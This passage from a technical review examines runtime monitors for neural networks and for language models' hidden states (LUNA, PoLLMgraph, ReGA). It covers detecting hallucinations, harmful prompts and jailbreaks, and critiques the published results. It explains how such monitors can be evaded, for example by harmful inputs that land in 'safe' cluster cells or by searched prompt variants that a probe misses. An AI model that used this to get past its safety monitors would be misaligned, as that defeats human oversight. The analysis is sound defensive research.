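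The worked example uses a layer with two neurons. The box for one class runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. If the network predicts that class, the monitor accepts the vector (0.03, 0.35) and warns about (0.10, 0.35). It also warns about (0.40, 0.50), even though this vector lies in the other class's box, because the activations match a class the network did not predict.

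The clustering matters because a box records no relation between neurons, so a single box around two separate groups of points also covers the empty space between them. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) measures this space by dividing the large box into equal cells and counting those that the smaller boxes touch. In an example with five points and a 5-by-5 grid, two smaller boxes touch only 7 cells. A monitor with one large box would also accept vectors in the other 18, though none of the five points lies there.

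Wu and colleagues also build boxes around training images that the network misclassified. If a new vector lies in both a "correct" box and an "incorrect" box, the monitor returns "uncertain". If this happens often, either the boxes are too large or the network does not separate correctly classified images from misclassified ones at that layer.

### Choosing the size of the region

Enlarging a box can only turn warnings into acceptances, whether those warnings were correct or false alarms. A larger box therefore gives fewer false alarms but more misses. Increasing the allowed Hamming distance has the same effect on a pattern monitor.

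Henzinger and colleagues tested this by training a network on five of the ten digits and then showing it all ten. Enlarging the boxes by 9% was just enough to remove every false alarm on the test images. Larger boxes could only have let more of the unknown digits through. For traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they used coarser clusters and added 10% to each box because the training images did not cover the full ranges of activation values.

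Wu and colleagues tried 12 clustering settings on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. With most settings, the monitors rejected very few digits but also accepted many of the clothing pictures. Smaller boxes rejected more of the clothing, but boxes shrunk to single training vectors would accept only those vectors.

In an experiment by Henzinger and colleagues, monitoring more layers helped more than using a tighter shape in one layer. The tighter shapes were "octagons", boxes with extra diagonal limits for each pair of neurons. Plain boxes in four layers caught more unknown digits than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds to run instead of 121.

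### What these monitors guarantee

In 2018, Cheng and colleagues called their monitor sound because it warns only when a pattern is absent from the stored set. Henzinger and colleagues prove a similar property for boxes, that the monitor accepts every input used to build it. They also prove that if the boxes have "converged", meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them, every warning corresponds to a real error. But checking for convergence would mean trying every possible image of the class, so nobody can know that boxes built in practice have converged.

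All of these results limit false alarms, but none guarantees soundness in the program-analysis sense, which would rule out misses. The boxes over-approximate the training data rather than the network's dangerous behaviour, so the activations for a picture of something entirely new can fall inside a box.

A box can still be part of a sound monitor if a verification program proves that the layers after the monitored one cannot produce an unsafe output from any point in the box. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes this method, in which an engineer first specifies the set of unsafe outputs. The proof is much easier than verifying the whole network, because the program can ignore the image and all the earlier layers. At runtime, the monitor warns whenever the vector leaves the box, so no unsafe output can occur without a warning.

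The method needs a property that depends only on the output, such as "the steering angle exceeds 30 degrees". Misclassification does not qualify, because whether the label "stop sign" is wrong depends on the image. A later method draws boxes around harmful prompts instead of normal data.

### Allowing for small changes in the input

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, put a monitor on a small vehicle on a laboratory race track. Slight changes in the light could trigger false alarms. To address this, Cheng stores, for each training image, every pattern that a slightly altered version of the image could produce.

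The program starts with a range from Δ below to Δ above each pixel value and carries these ranges through the network one layer at a time. For example, suppose a neuron computes x₁ − x₂ from two inputs, and Δ = 0.05. If a training image gives x₁ = 0.50 and x₂ = 0.30, the inputs range over 0.45 to 0.55 and 0.25 to 0.35, so the difference lies between 0.10 and 0.30. The neuron is on across this whole range, so the program stores a 1. If another image gives 0.32 and 0.30, the difference lies between −0.08 and 0.12. The neuron could be on or off, so the program stores a dash and accepts both. A box monitor stores the ends of the ranges instead, which makes the box larger than one built from the exact activations.

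The monitor is guaranteed never to warn about an input that lies within Δ of a training input in every coordinate, such as a training image in which each pixel has changed by at most Δ. An engineer can also start the ranges at a later layer, in which case "within Δ" refers to the values at that layer.

The guarantee covers only inputs within Δ of a training image. Inputs further away may or may not cause a warning, and the network can still misclassify inputs that the monitor accepts. These can include adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. If the attacker starts from a training image and stays within Δ of it, the monitor is certain to accept the altered image, even if the network misclassifies it.

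On the race track, the robust version cut false alarms from 0.62% of images to 0.125%. At ten images per second, this reduced the average rate from one false alarm every 16 seconds to one every 80 seconds. The robust version detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever warned about anything.

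### From 84 neurons to 4,096

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka put the practical limit of a decision diagram at about 200 variables. On a computer with 8 GB of memory, Henzinger and colleagues could build the diagram for a layer of 40 neurons but ran out of memory with 84. In the worst case, the computation needed to work with a diagram grows exponentially with the number of variables, though *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) notes that modern software does much better in practice.

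A hidden state in a language model often has 4,096 dimensions, so a diagram with 200 variables would cover less than 5% of them. Choosing the most important dimensions is also harder than it was for stop signs, because the model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens instead of a few dozen classes.

The limit applies only to decision diagrams. In *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, Olber, Radlak and colleagues store the patterns in a structure designed for finding the nearest neighbour. A pattern of 4,096 bits takes 512 bytes, so a million of them fit in about half a gigabyte. A box with 4,096 dimensions needs only 8,192 numbers, a lower and an upper bound for each dimension.

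With so many dimensions, false alarms are a bigger obstacle than storage. Suppose a box covers the activations from 10,000 training images, and a new image comes from the same source. Each neuron's new value is equally likely to take any rank among the 10,001 values, so it falls outside the old range with a probability of about 2 in 10,001. On average, a new image then breaks 0.017 limits in a layer of 84 neurons and 0.82 in a layer of 4,096. If the neurons were independent, the monitor would reject about 2% of ordinary images with the smaller layer and 56% with the larger one. Real neurons are correlated, which lowers these rejection rates, but rejecting an image for one broken limit still suits small layers better than large ones.

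### Recent comparisons with other detectors

Newer range monitors avoid this problem by counting violations and warning only when the count exceeds a threshold. Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026) do this in *RangeAD*, which stores one range per neuron, excluding the most extreme training values, and counts the neurons that fall outside their ranges. They applied it to as many as 17,664 neurons of a vision transformer, far more than a decision diagram could hold.

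The results are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Against a mixture of astronomy pictures and optical illusions, the count scored 0.97, while the best of three standard anomaly detectors scored 0.68. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the standard detectors did not have the transformer's internal values, and two of them had only a tenth of the reference images. On the optical illusions alone, one of the standard detectors scored slightly higher than the count.

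Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) run a harder test in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. They keep the boxes per class and cluster. For each class, they score an image by how far it lies outside the nearest box, then average these scores, weighted by the network's class probabilities. Their main comparison includes eleven other detectors that, like the boxes, use an already trained network's outputs or internal values. The first four rows below are for ResNets, a standard type of image network, and the last two are for vision transformers.

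| Training images | Very different images: boxes | Very different images: best rival | Similar images: boxes | Similar images: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.951 | 0.935 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.803 | 0.813 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.841 | 0.848 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.951 | 0.965 | 0.779 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet-1K (ViT) | 0.921 | 0.928 | 0.812 | 0.801 |
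| ImageNet-1K (Swin) | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.823 | 0.790 |

So the 2019 idea still performs well, at least when it gives a graded score instead of a yes or no. The strongest competing method varies from row to row, and no method is best in every row. The main comparison also omits the detector from *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which combines each neuron's value with its influence on the output. That detector beat 21 earlier methods on three of the same benchmarks.

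An AUROC of 0.78 is still far too low for a usable alarm. On the ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the similar but unfamiliar images would also flag 68% of the familiar ones.

These benchmarks measure whether a detector recognises unfamiliar images. A safety engineer cares more about whether the network is wrong, and a network can be right about an unfamiliar image or wrong about a familiar one. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a box monitor on actual errors, using a network that finds the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The monitor caught only about a fifth of these errors, or 4.0% of all images, and wrongly rejected another 6.6% of all images. Its warnings were therefore right 38% of the time,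 compared with the 20% expected from random warnings.

The monitor did no better on corrupted images. With the heaviest random noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images and the box monitor caught failures on only 4.7%. A much simpler check of brightness, saturation and two other image statistics caught every failure, but only by rejecting every image. On the uncorrupted images, Dario and colleagues combined the boxes with this check and another on the aircraft's position. The combination caught about half of the errors and wrongly rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good images for use in a safety-critical system.

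## LUNA: a Markov chain over a language model's hidden states

A network that reads or writes a sequence produces a new hidden state at every step, so a monitor can record which abstract states are normal and which usually follow which. *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) did this for recurrent networks. It grouped the hidden states into abstract states and modelled the moves between them as a Markov chain. Each input produces a trace, the sequence of abstract states the network passes through. *DeepStellar* defined two measures of how similar two traces are, and used its model to detect adversarial inputs, which can look ordinary to a person and still produce an unusual trace. Its predecessor, *DeepCruiser* (2018), used the same kind of model to guide the testing of a speech-to-text system, and *MARBLE* (Du, Li and colleagues) used one to analyse how robust recurrent networks are.

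A Markov chain avoids the alphabet problem that makes automata impractical for language models, because it needs only one probability for each ordered pair of states. With 200 states, it needs 40,000 probabilities, whether the vocabulary has two tokens or 50,000.

The Markov assumption is harder to justify for a language model than for a recurrent network. In a recurrent network, the hidden state and the next symbol determine the next hidden state, so only grouping the states loses information. In a transformer, attention also draws on every earlier position, so the latest hidden state and the next symbol don't determine the next hidden state, even without grouping. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025), which estimates how difficult a model finds a question, avoids this problem by combining the hidden states from all positions so far into one large state. The assumption then holds by construction,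 but, as with full context windows, such a state almost never occurs twice.

### From hidden states to scores

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) builds its Markov chains from the hidden state at a single position or, in some versions, at two or three positions in a row. It first runs the language model on example texts and records the hidden states. Llama-7b has 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers per token. Principal component analysis (PCA) then shortens the recorded vectors by keeping only their coordinates along the k directions in which they vary most.

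The program can divide the shortened vectors into abstract states with a grid or by clustering. A grid cuts each of the k dimensions into m equal intervals, which gives m^k cells. With clustering, the builder chooses the number of groups. The probability of moving from state x to state y is the number of recorded moves from x to y divided by the total number of recorded moves out of x.

To distinguish good behaviour from bad, Song and colleagues attach a score to each abstract state, a step they call semantics binding. Each hidden state gets the score of the text it came from, such as the probability that an answer is true, and the abstract state's score is the average over its hidden states. If an abstract state contains three hidden states, two from answers rated 0.9 and one from an answer rated 0.3, its score is 0.7.

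To judge a new answer, LUNA averages the scores of the states that the answer passes through. In one example, a language model wrote that water vapour is denser than air, which is false. LUNA flagged the answer because its average score was 0.04. The score at the word "denser" was only 0.01.

For unfamiliar or adversarial inputs, LUNA scores transitions instead of states, using each transition's probability as its score. A low average means that the text's transitions were rare in the training data. In another example, an ordinary sentence averaged 0.78 and one rewritten in Shakespearean style averaged 0.34. A builder could also add scores for harmlessness, but Song and colleagues did not test any.

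LUNA never computes a reachability probability, the usual reason to use a Markov chain in a safety monitor. With a plain chain, the truthfulness score is an average over states and does not use the transitions, so the same states in reverse order would give the same score.

### Measuring the quality of the chain

Song and colleagues collected six measures of the abstract model and proposed six more for the scores attached to it. Some of the twelve compare the chain with data from the real network, while others describe only the chain.

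| Measure | What it computes | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Succinctness | Abstract states divided by recorded hidden states | Nothing beyond the size of the data |
| Sink states | How often a state leads only back to itself | Nothing |
| Stationary distribution entropy | How unpredictable the chain's moves are in the long run | Reference chains that mostly stay put or move at random |
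| Coverage | How much of the test data falls outside the known states | New hidden states |
| Sensitivity | Share of hidden states that change group after a tiny shift | Shifted copies of real hidden states |
| Perplexity | How poorly the chain predicts real traces, and how far this differs between normal and abnormal texts | Real traces |
| Preciseness | How close an abstract state's score is to the scores of the data in it | Real scores |
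| Value trends (two measures) | How near the scores along a trace come to the correct label | Known labels |
| Semantics entropy, derivative trend and surprise | How the scores vary along a trace | Nothing outside the trace |

Of the twelve measures, perplexity comes closest to measuring the fidelity of the transitions. A chain that gives every move in a trace a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10 on that trace, and a chain that predicts every move with certainty has a perplexity of 1. But Song and colleagues report the difference in perplexity between normal and abnormal texts, so a good value shows only that the chain separates the two. The chain may still predict both badly. None of the twelve measures tests the Markov assumption, for example by checking whether earlier states help to predict the next one.

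Preciseness predicted detection performance best. Its correlation with AUROC was between 0.81 and 1.00 across ten combinations of task and model. For perplexity, the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.90 in nine of the ten and about zero in the other. Neither result is surprising, since both measures come close to measuring detection performance itself. Both also need labelled examples of the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch. Succinctness and coverage don't need these labels, but their correlation with AUROC was positive for some tasks and negative for others, so they are a poor guide for choosing a chain.

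### What LUNA detected

The experiments used three open models from 2023, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and 180 combinations of settings. Song and colleagues tested for false answers with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and used a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 to classify the answers as true or false. They counted code as correct if it passed all the tests, and used GPT-3.5 to judge summaries of code.

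Before measuring detection, LUNA tested whether each chain's transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal texts. Between 20% and 64% of the settings passed, depending on the task and model. The averages in this table cover only those settings, so a builder choosing settings at random should expect lower results.

| Task | Language model | Average AUROC | Best AUROC | States in the best chain |
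|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences rewritten in another style | Alpaca-7b | 0.55 | 0.65 | 200 |
| Sentences rewritten in another style | Llama2-7b | 0.63 | 0.85 | 200 |
| Adversarial inputs | Alpaca-7b | 0.59 | 0.83 | Over 10^11 |
| Adversarial inputs | Llama2-7b | 0.62 | 0.80 | About 760,000 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Alpaca-7b | 0.67 | 0.71 | 125 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Llama2-7b | 0.64 | 0.69 | 400 |
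| Wrong code (HumanEval) | CodeLlama-13b | 0.69 | 0.90 | 600 |
| Wrong code (MBPP) | CodeLlama-13b | 0.67 | 0.73 | 100,000 |
| Poor code summaries (CodeSearchNet) | CodeLlama-13b | 0.66 | 0.70 | 200 |
| Poor code summaries (TL-CodeSum) | CodeLlama-13b | 0.70 | 0.74 | 200 |

The average results are better than guessing but weak for an alarm. The best results overstate performance because they were chosen from many settings after the scores were known. This matters most for the 0.90 on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems.

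The adversarial inputs contained words changed to make a language model misjudge, for example, whether a sentence is positive or negative. These inputs differ from jailbreaks, and they were written to fool the language model rather than to evade LUNA, so the 0.83 is weak evidence of how LUNA would cope with an attacker who knew about it.

Song and colleagues also tried hidden Markov models, which assume that a second, unobserved chain of latent states produces the sequence of abstract states. (These latent states are different from the network's hidden states.) Hidden Markov models did worse, and the top five settings for every task all used plain chains. The number of PCA dimensions mattered surprisingly little. One was too few, but ten worked about as well as the full hidden state.

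### PoLLMgraph and hallucinations

*PoLLMgraph* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on transitions to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. The paper shares two authors with LUNA. By default, the method keeps 1,024 PCA dimensions and sorts the hidden states into 250 abstract states.

The simpler version learns one Markov chain from hallucinated answers and another from factual ones, then compares how likely each chain is to have produced a new trace. If a move from state x to state y has a probability of 0.3 in the first chain and 0.1 in the second, seeing that move triples the odds that the answer is a hallucination. The other version uses a hidden Markov model with 100 latent states and records how often each latent state occurs in hallucinated and in factual answers.

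Both versions needed only 82 labelled examples from TruthfulQA. The ranges below cover four language models with 13 billion parameters. The first two rows show results with clustering. HaluEval is another set of questions with true and hallucinated answers.

| Detector | AUROC on TruthfulQA | AUROC on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| PoLLMgraph, hidden Markov model | 0.83–0.88 | 0.71–0.74 |
| PoLLMgraph, plain Markov chains | 0.71–0.73 | 0.62–0.68 |
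| Neural classifier on the last token's hidden state | 0.64–0.67 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Checking whether repeated answers agree | 0.60–0.65 | 0.62–0.67 |

The hidden Markov model wins clearly, the reverse of what happened with LUNA. Zhu and colleagues attribute PoLLMgraph's advantage over other detectors to its use of state transitions, but their own formula for the winning version casts doubt on this. To make a prediction, they assume that each latent state s depends on whether the answer is a hallucination (y), and no longer on the previous latent state. The probability then splits into one factor for each token's abstract state o:

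P(y | trace) ∝ P(y) × ∏ₜ Σₛ P(s | y) P(oₜ | s).

The order of the tokens makes no difference to this product. Transitions influence the model during training, but the version that uses them to make predictions, the plain chain, did much worse. A simpler explanation for the gain is that PoLLMgraph uses every token of the answer, while all the rival detectors based on hidden states use only the last one. The gap also shrinks with more training data. When Zhu and colleagues trained on 75% of the examples for one language model, PoLLMgraph reached 0.89 and two rivals reached 0.84.

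PoLLMgraph did less well on unfamiliar subjects. When the training examples came from only a quarter of TruthfulQA's 38 question categories, the AUROC fell from 0.83–0.88 to 0.71–0.74, so some of the original score seems to depend on having seen similar questions. The method also had trouble with open-ended questions. It labeled one answer factual even though it claimed that scientists are covering up parallel universes, and it flagged a correct answer about eating watermelon seeds.

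### Why the number of states grew

*ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2025) says that LUNA needs between hundreds and millions of abstract states to be effective. Song and colleagues tried an even wider range of grid sizes, from 125 cells (three dimensions with five intervals each) to about 580 billion (ten dimensions with 15 intervals each).

Almost all the cells in such a grid are empty. The adversarial dataset contains 11,484 texts. Even if each had 100 tokens, they would produce about 1.1 million hidden states, enough to occupy at most one cell in 500,000. Most occupied cells would probably hold only a few hidden states, too few to estimate transition probabilities. If the training data contain only one transition out of a cell, the chain gives that transition a probability of 1.

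A grid this fine mostly records the sequences of cells that the training texts passed through, much like the stored activation patterns of an image classifier. That may be why very fine grids did best on adversarial inputs, where LUNA's score measures familiarity. For detecting false answers, 125 cells were enough to match the best result on Alpaca-7b. Beyond some point, finer grids stopped helping, and AUROC eventually fell to 0.5, presumably because nearly every new hidden state then landed in a cell that the training data had never visited.

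PCA chooses the directions in which the hidden states vary most, but most of that variation is unrelated to the property being monitored. Texts differ far more obviously in subject, grammar and style than in whether they are true. Suppose only one of ten directions carries information about truth. A monitor that divided only that direction into ten intervals would have ten states. A grid that divided all ten directions this way would have 10^10 cells, splitting each of the ten useful intervals into a billion cells. With a million labelled hidden states, the small monitor would have an average of 100,000 per state, while the grid would have one for every 10,000 cells.

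Clustering avoids the empty cells, but it still groups hidden states by overall similarity. "Water vapour is denser than air" and "air is denser than water vapour" contain the same words, so many of their hidden states may fall into the same clusters. Each such cluster's score then averages a true answer with a false one. Using more clusters can separate the two, but leaves fewer labelled examples in each. This tradeoff fits Song and colleagues' results, in which AUROC rose quickly with the number of clusters, peaked at around 1,000 and then declined.

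Wei and colleagues conclude that a language model's feature space is too large for one general-purpose abstract model to work for every safety question. Their method clusters hidden states using only the directions related to safety. For comparison, they built a LUNA-style chain, which caught an average of only 21% of the harmful prompts in a standard test set.

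## ReGA: clustering only the safety-related directions

Wei and colleagues keep LUNA's clusters and Markov chain, but build them from texts that differ mainly in whether they are harmful. Their method, ReGA ("representation-guided abstraction"), needs only 32 abstract states. It catches most plainly worded harmful requests, but only about a third of jailbreaks.

### Building the abstract states

The builder starts with 640 example texts: 256 safe prompts, 256 safe conversations, 64 harmful prompts and 64 harmful conversations. A conversation is a prompt followed by a response. The safe examples come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as "What are the three primary colors?" The harmful ones come from AdvBench, a collection of requests for things like hacking scripts.

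The program runs the language model on each text and records the hidden state at the middle layer. Wei and colleagues expected early layers to contain only low-level features of the text, and late layers to reflect whether the model was going to refuse. On Vicuna, one of the models they tested, the AUROC was 0.820 with the first layer, 0.983 with the middle layer and 0.889 with the last.

PCA then reduces each hidden state to its coordinates along eight directions, without using the labels "safe" and "harmful". The builder chooses texts so that harmfulness should be a major source of variation, but the eight directions can also capture any other difference between Alpaca and AdvBench, or between prompts and conversations.

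K-means sorts the 640 shortened vectors into 32 clusters, and each cluster becomes an abstract state. Each state's score is the fraction of its texts that are safe, so a cluster with 23 safe texts and 2 harmful ones scores 0.92. Since 80% of the examples are safe, a cluster unrelated to safety would score about 0.8, not 0.5.

With 640 texts and 32 clusters, each cluster contains 20 texts on average. LUNA's finest grids had far more cells than data points, so ReGA's state scores are more reliable estimates.

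### Scoring a new text

The model produces a hidden state at every token of a new text. For each hidden state, the monitor computes the eight numbers and finds the nearest cluster centre, which turns the text into a sequence of abstract states. The builder estimated the transition probabilities from the safe examples alone, so a low probability means the transition is rare in safe text.

The monitor looks only at the last few states. With the default of three, it adds up three state scores *u* and two transition probabilities *T*:

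score = u(a) + u(b) + u(c) + T(a→b) + T(b→c).

The maximum score is 5, and the monitor blocks text that scores below a threshold. It scores the prompt before the model answers and the whole conversation afterwards, then keeps the lower score.

Wei and colleagues suggest two thresholds. The standard one classifies the example texts most accurately. The lenient one equals the lowest score of any safe example, so that the monitor accepts all of them. A single safe example with an unusually low score can therefore lower the lenient threshold considerably.

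ReGA's worked example uses the last five states instead of three, which raises the maximum score to 9. The prompt to Vicuna is a request for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities.

| Position | Abstract state | State score | Probability of the move into this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.92 | – |
| 2 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 24 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
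| Total | | 3.00 | 1.77 |

The score is 4.77, which is below the standard threshold of 5.34, so the monitor blocks the prompt. The state scores and the transition probabilities fall at the same point, largely because safe texts rarely enter state 24. Moves into that state are therefore rare, and its share of safe texts is low.

The two terms can also conflict. "How to sing a song without drawing attention?" ends with two transitions that are rare in safe text, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02. But its state scores are all at least 0.80, and its total of about 5.9 (6.0 in the paper's rounding) is high enough for the monitor to accept it. A jailbreak disguised as a simulation game scores 5.0, so the monitor blocks it by a small margin.

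### What the Markov chain contributes

Wei and colleagues use the chain only for scoring and never compute a reachability probability. The chain describes safe text, so it could give the probability that a safe text enters a suspicious state, but monitoring requires the probability that the current text leads to harm. The sum of the transition probabilities is also not the probability of the path, which would be their product. ReGA's score is a heuristic and provides no guarantee about what the language model will write.

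The Markov assumption is also doubtful. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) tests abstract states in transformers on data from hidden Markov models, where the correct states are known. Even there, it treats as unsupported the claim that a first-order Markov chain describes the transformer's full computation. ReGA doesn't depend on that claim, because its transition term only has to help separate safe texts from harmful ones.

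An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, suggests that the term helps. On prompts, the average AUROC was 0.920 for state scores, 0.865 for transitions and 0.975 for the full score. On conversations, it was 0.935, 0.880 and 0.985, respectively.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of combining the two terms. The figures for the separate terms are averages over individual states or transitions, while the full score sums several of each. Some of the gain may come from using several positions. A fairer test would compare the full score with the sum of the state scores alone.

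### Results on plainly worded requests

Wei and colleagues tested six open models with 7 billion parameters. The AUROC values below are for further examples from Alpaca and AdvBench. The other columns use the standard threshold and average each model's results over four other datasets.

| Language model | AUROC, prompts | AUROC, conversations | Harmful inputs caught | Ordinary inputs blocked | Jailbreaks caught |
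|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.983 | 0.984 | 94% | 4% | 49% |
| Llama 2 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 93% | 3% | 51% |
| Qwen | 0.998 | 1.000 | 100% | 9% | 46% |
| Mistral | 0.998 | 1.000 | 92% | 1% | 40% |
| Koala | 0.890 | 0.925 | 53% | 1% | 7% |
| Baichuan | 0.985 | 1.000 | 91% | 1% | 18% |
| Average | 0.975 | 0.985 | 87% | 3% | 35% |

ReGA's AUROC values are far higher than LUNA's, but its task is easier. Distinguishing Alpaca prompts from AdvBench prompts takes very little detail. On Vicuna, eight clusters in two dimensions reached 0.988. Using more dimensions sometimes lowered the score. In 16 dimensions, 16 clusters scored only 0.870, while 64 clusters scored 0.987.

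A monitor can also do well on this test by recognising which dataset a text came from. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) showed this with linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates and compare it with a threshold. A probe on an early layer of Vicuna was better at telling two harmless datasets apart (AUROC 0.866) than at telling harmful prompts from benign ones (0.643). A probe on the middle layer separated harmful prompts from benign ones well (0.933), but it also separated the two harmless datasets (0.792). *False Sense of Security* (2025) likewise argues that probes for detecting malicious inputs fail to generalise.

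ReGA's results on other datasets are therefore more informative, and 87% is still a good catch rate for such a small model. False alarms need a harder test, because the ordinary inputs were general questions and conversations, but people also ask harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their middle-layer probe to block about 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the benign prompts that a benchmark had matched to its harmful ones.

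ReGA's detection rate also varies with the type of harm. On a set of requests sorted by subject, it caught 76% of those on inappropriate topics and 72% of those for hate speech, but only 47% of those for help with crimes or other legal wrongs and 36% of those for advice that the model is not qualified to give.

ReGA performed much worse on Koala than on the other models, classifying only 61% of its test prompts correctly with the lenient threshold. Half of those prompts were harmful, so if ReGA accepted nearly all the safe ones, it caught only about a fifth of the harmful ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that Koala is a less capable model whose hidden states do not represent safety clearly. They base this on public rankings of the models and do not test it directly.

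ReGA also worked on models twice the size with the same number of clusters. Its AUROC on prompts was 0.980 for Vicuna-13B, 0.992 for Llama-2-13B and 0.995 for Qwen-14B. However, these results come from the Alpaca and AdvBench task, on which ReGA already scored almost perfectly with the smaller models.

### Results on jailbreaks

The jailbreaks include harmful requests from a benchmark, reworded in three ways, and 1,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a more varied and complex collection.

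| Jailbreaks | Caught, standard threshold | Caught, lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Technical terms | 40% | 32% |
| Misspellings | 40% | 29% |
| Role-playing | 48% | 38% |
| WildJailbreak | 14% | 9% |
| Average | 35% | 27% |

ReGA catches only 41% of jailbreaks at the standard threshold even when Koala is excluded, so Koala is not the main reason for the low average. ReGA misses more than half of role-playing attacks, although Wei and colleagues describe its detection of them as strong. They acknowledge that the results on WildJailbreak are weak and need further work.

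As with LUNA's adversarial inputs, nobody wrote these prompts to evade the monitor, so the catch rates probably overstate how well the monitor protects against an attacker who knows about it.

A catch rate also does not measure how many of the blocked attacks would have succeeded without the monitor, and many jailbreaks fail on their own. In an extreme case on Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway.

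### Inputs in the same cell

Each ReGA cluster occupies a cell, the region of the eight-dimensional space that is closer to its centre than to any other cluster's. The monitor treats all hidden states in the same cell as identical. With 32 cells and three positions, there are 32³ = 32,768 possible sequences of cells, so the monitor can give at most 32,768 different scores. If it accepts a harmless prompt, it must also accept every harmful prompt with the same sequence.

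The cells are also large, because the abstract state depends only on the eight chosen directions, and a model with 4,096 dimensions has 4,088 others. Within those eight, ReGA assigns every hidden state to the nearest cluster centre, however far away it is, so a state unlike any of the examples can still receive a high safety score. The box monitors for image classifiers, by contrast, warn when activations fall far outside the training data.

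Clustering discards how far a state is from the boundary, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose a safe cluster is centred at −2 and a harmful one at +2, so the boundary is at 0. A harmful prompt would normally land near +2, but an altered version lands at −0.1. ReGA gives it the same state score as a typical safe prompt at −2. A monitor that used the number itself could treat −0.1 as suspicious, or move its threshold to −0.5 and block the prompt, though this would cause more false alarms.

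A hostile input can therefore pass as safe without imitating any particular safe text, as long as it lands in safe cells at the last few positions and its transitions are not too rare. Adding clusters would make each cell smaller, but 640 examples cannot support many more, and a smaller safe cell can still contain harmful inputs. A test set cannot rule this out because it covers only a few points in each cell. That would require a formal check of the whole cell, as researchers have done for classifiers.

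Continuous monitors are open to a similar attack, since they also accept every input on one side of a threshold. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. They then used a program to search for versions of those prompts that would get past the probe, and the probe blocked none of the 300 results because their scores fell in the same range as those of benign prompts. Avoiding clusters keeps more information but doesn't prevent this kind of attack.

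### How fair the comparison with other monitors is

Wei and colleagues compared ReGA with four alternatives on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and on real conversations from the Chat 1M dataset. The figures are averages over the six models, at the standard threshold for methods that have one.

| Monitor | HarmBench requests caught | Real chats blocked | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
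| ReGA | 81% | 3% | 0.01 |
| Small neural classifier on hidden states | 56% | 1% | 0.01 |
| LUNA-style chain | 21% | 13% | 0.01 |
| The same language model as a judge | 50% | 36% | 2.86 |
| Filter for text the model finds improbable | 4% | 11% | 0.01 |

The neural classifier is the most important comparison because it uses hidden states without clustering them. ReGA caught more, but it also blocked more real chats. Reporting AUROC for both, or catch rates at the same false-alarm rate, would have shown how much of the gap is due to the thresholds. A neural network can fit 640 examples so closely that many thresholds separate them perfectly, and the choice of threshold can greatly change the catch rate on new text.

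The classifier was also basic. It had three layers, was trained for 10 rounds, and read static representations instead of a sequence. Better probes seem to do about as well as ReGA. Alotaibi and Ahmed's linear probe on Vicuna caught 89% of JailbreakBench's plainly worded harmful prompts at a threshold that blocked 1.8% of general instructions. ReGA caught 94% of JailbreakBench prompts on Vicuna, with false-alarm rates of 1% to 6% on ordinary inputs. The two studies used different training data and thresholds, so the five-point gap is weak evidence about the value of clustering.

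The LUNA-style chain performed suspiciously badly. On Llama 2, it caught none of the HarmBench requests but blocked 3% of real chats, which is worse than blocking at random. Wei and colleagues blame its general-purpose states, which is plausible, but a poor threshold or an unsuitable score could have the same effect. LUNA's own results also varied widely with its settings, so a fair comparison would require tuning those settings for this task.

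The judge's results depended heavily on which 7-billion-parameter model was used. Koala flagged 99% of the harmful requests but also 69% of real chats, while Baichuan flagged none of the harmful requests. A separate model trained to recognise harmful text would have been a stronger baseline. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, one such model let through only 3% of prompts from one automated attack but 19% from another.

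### Whether clustering helps at all

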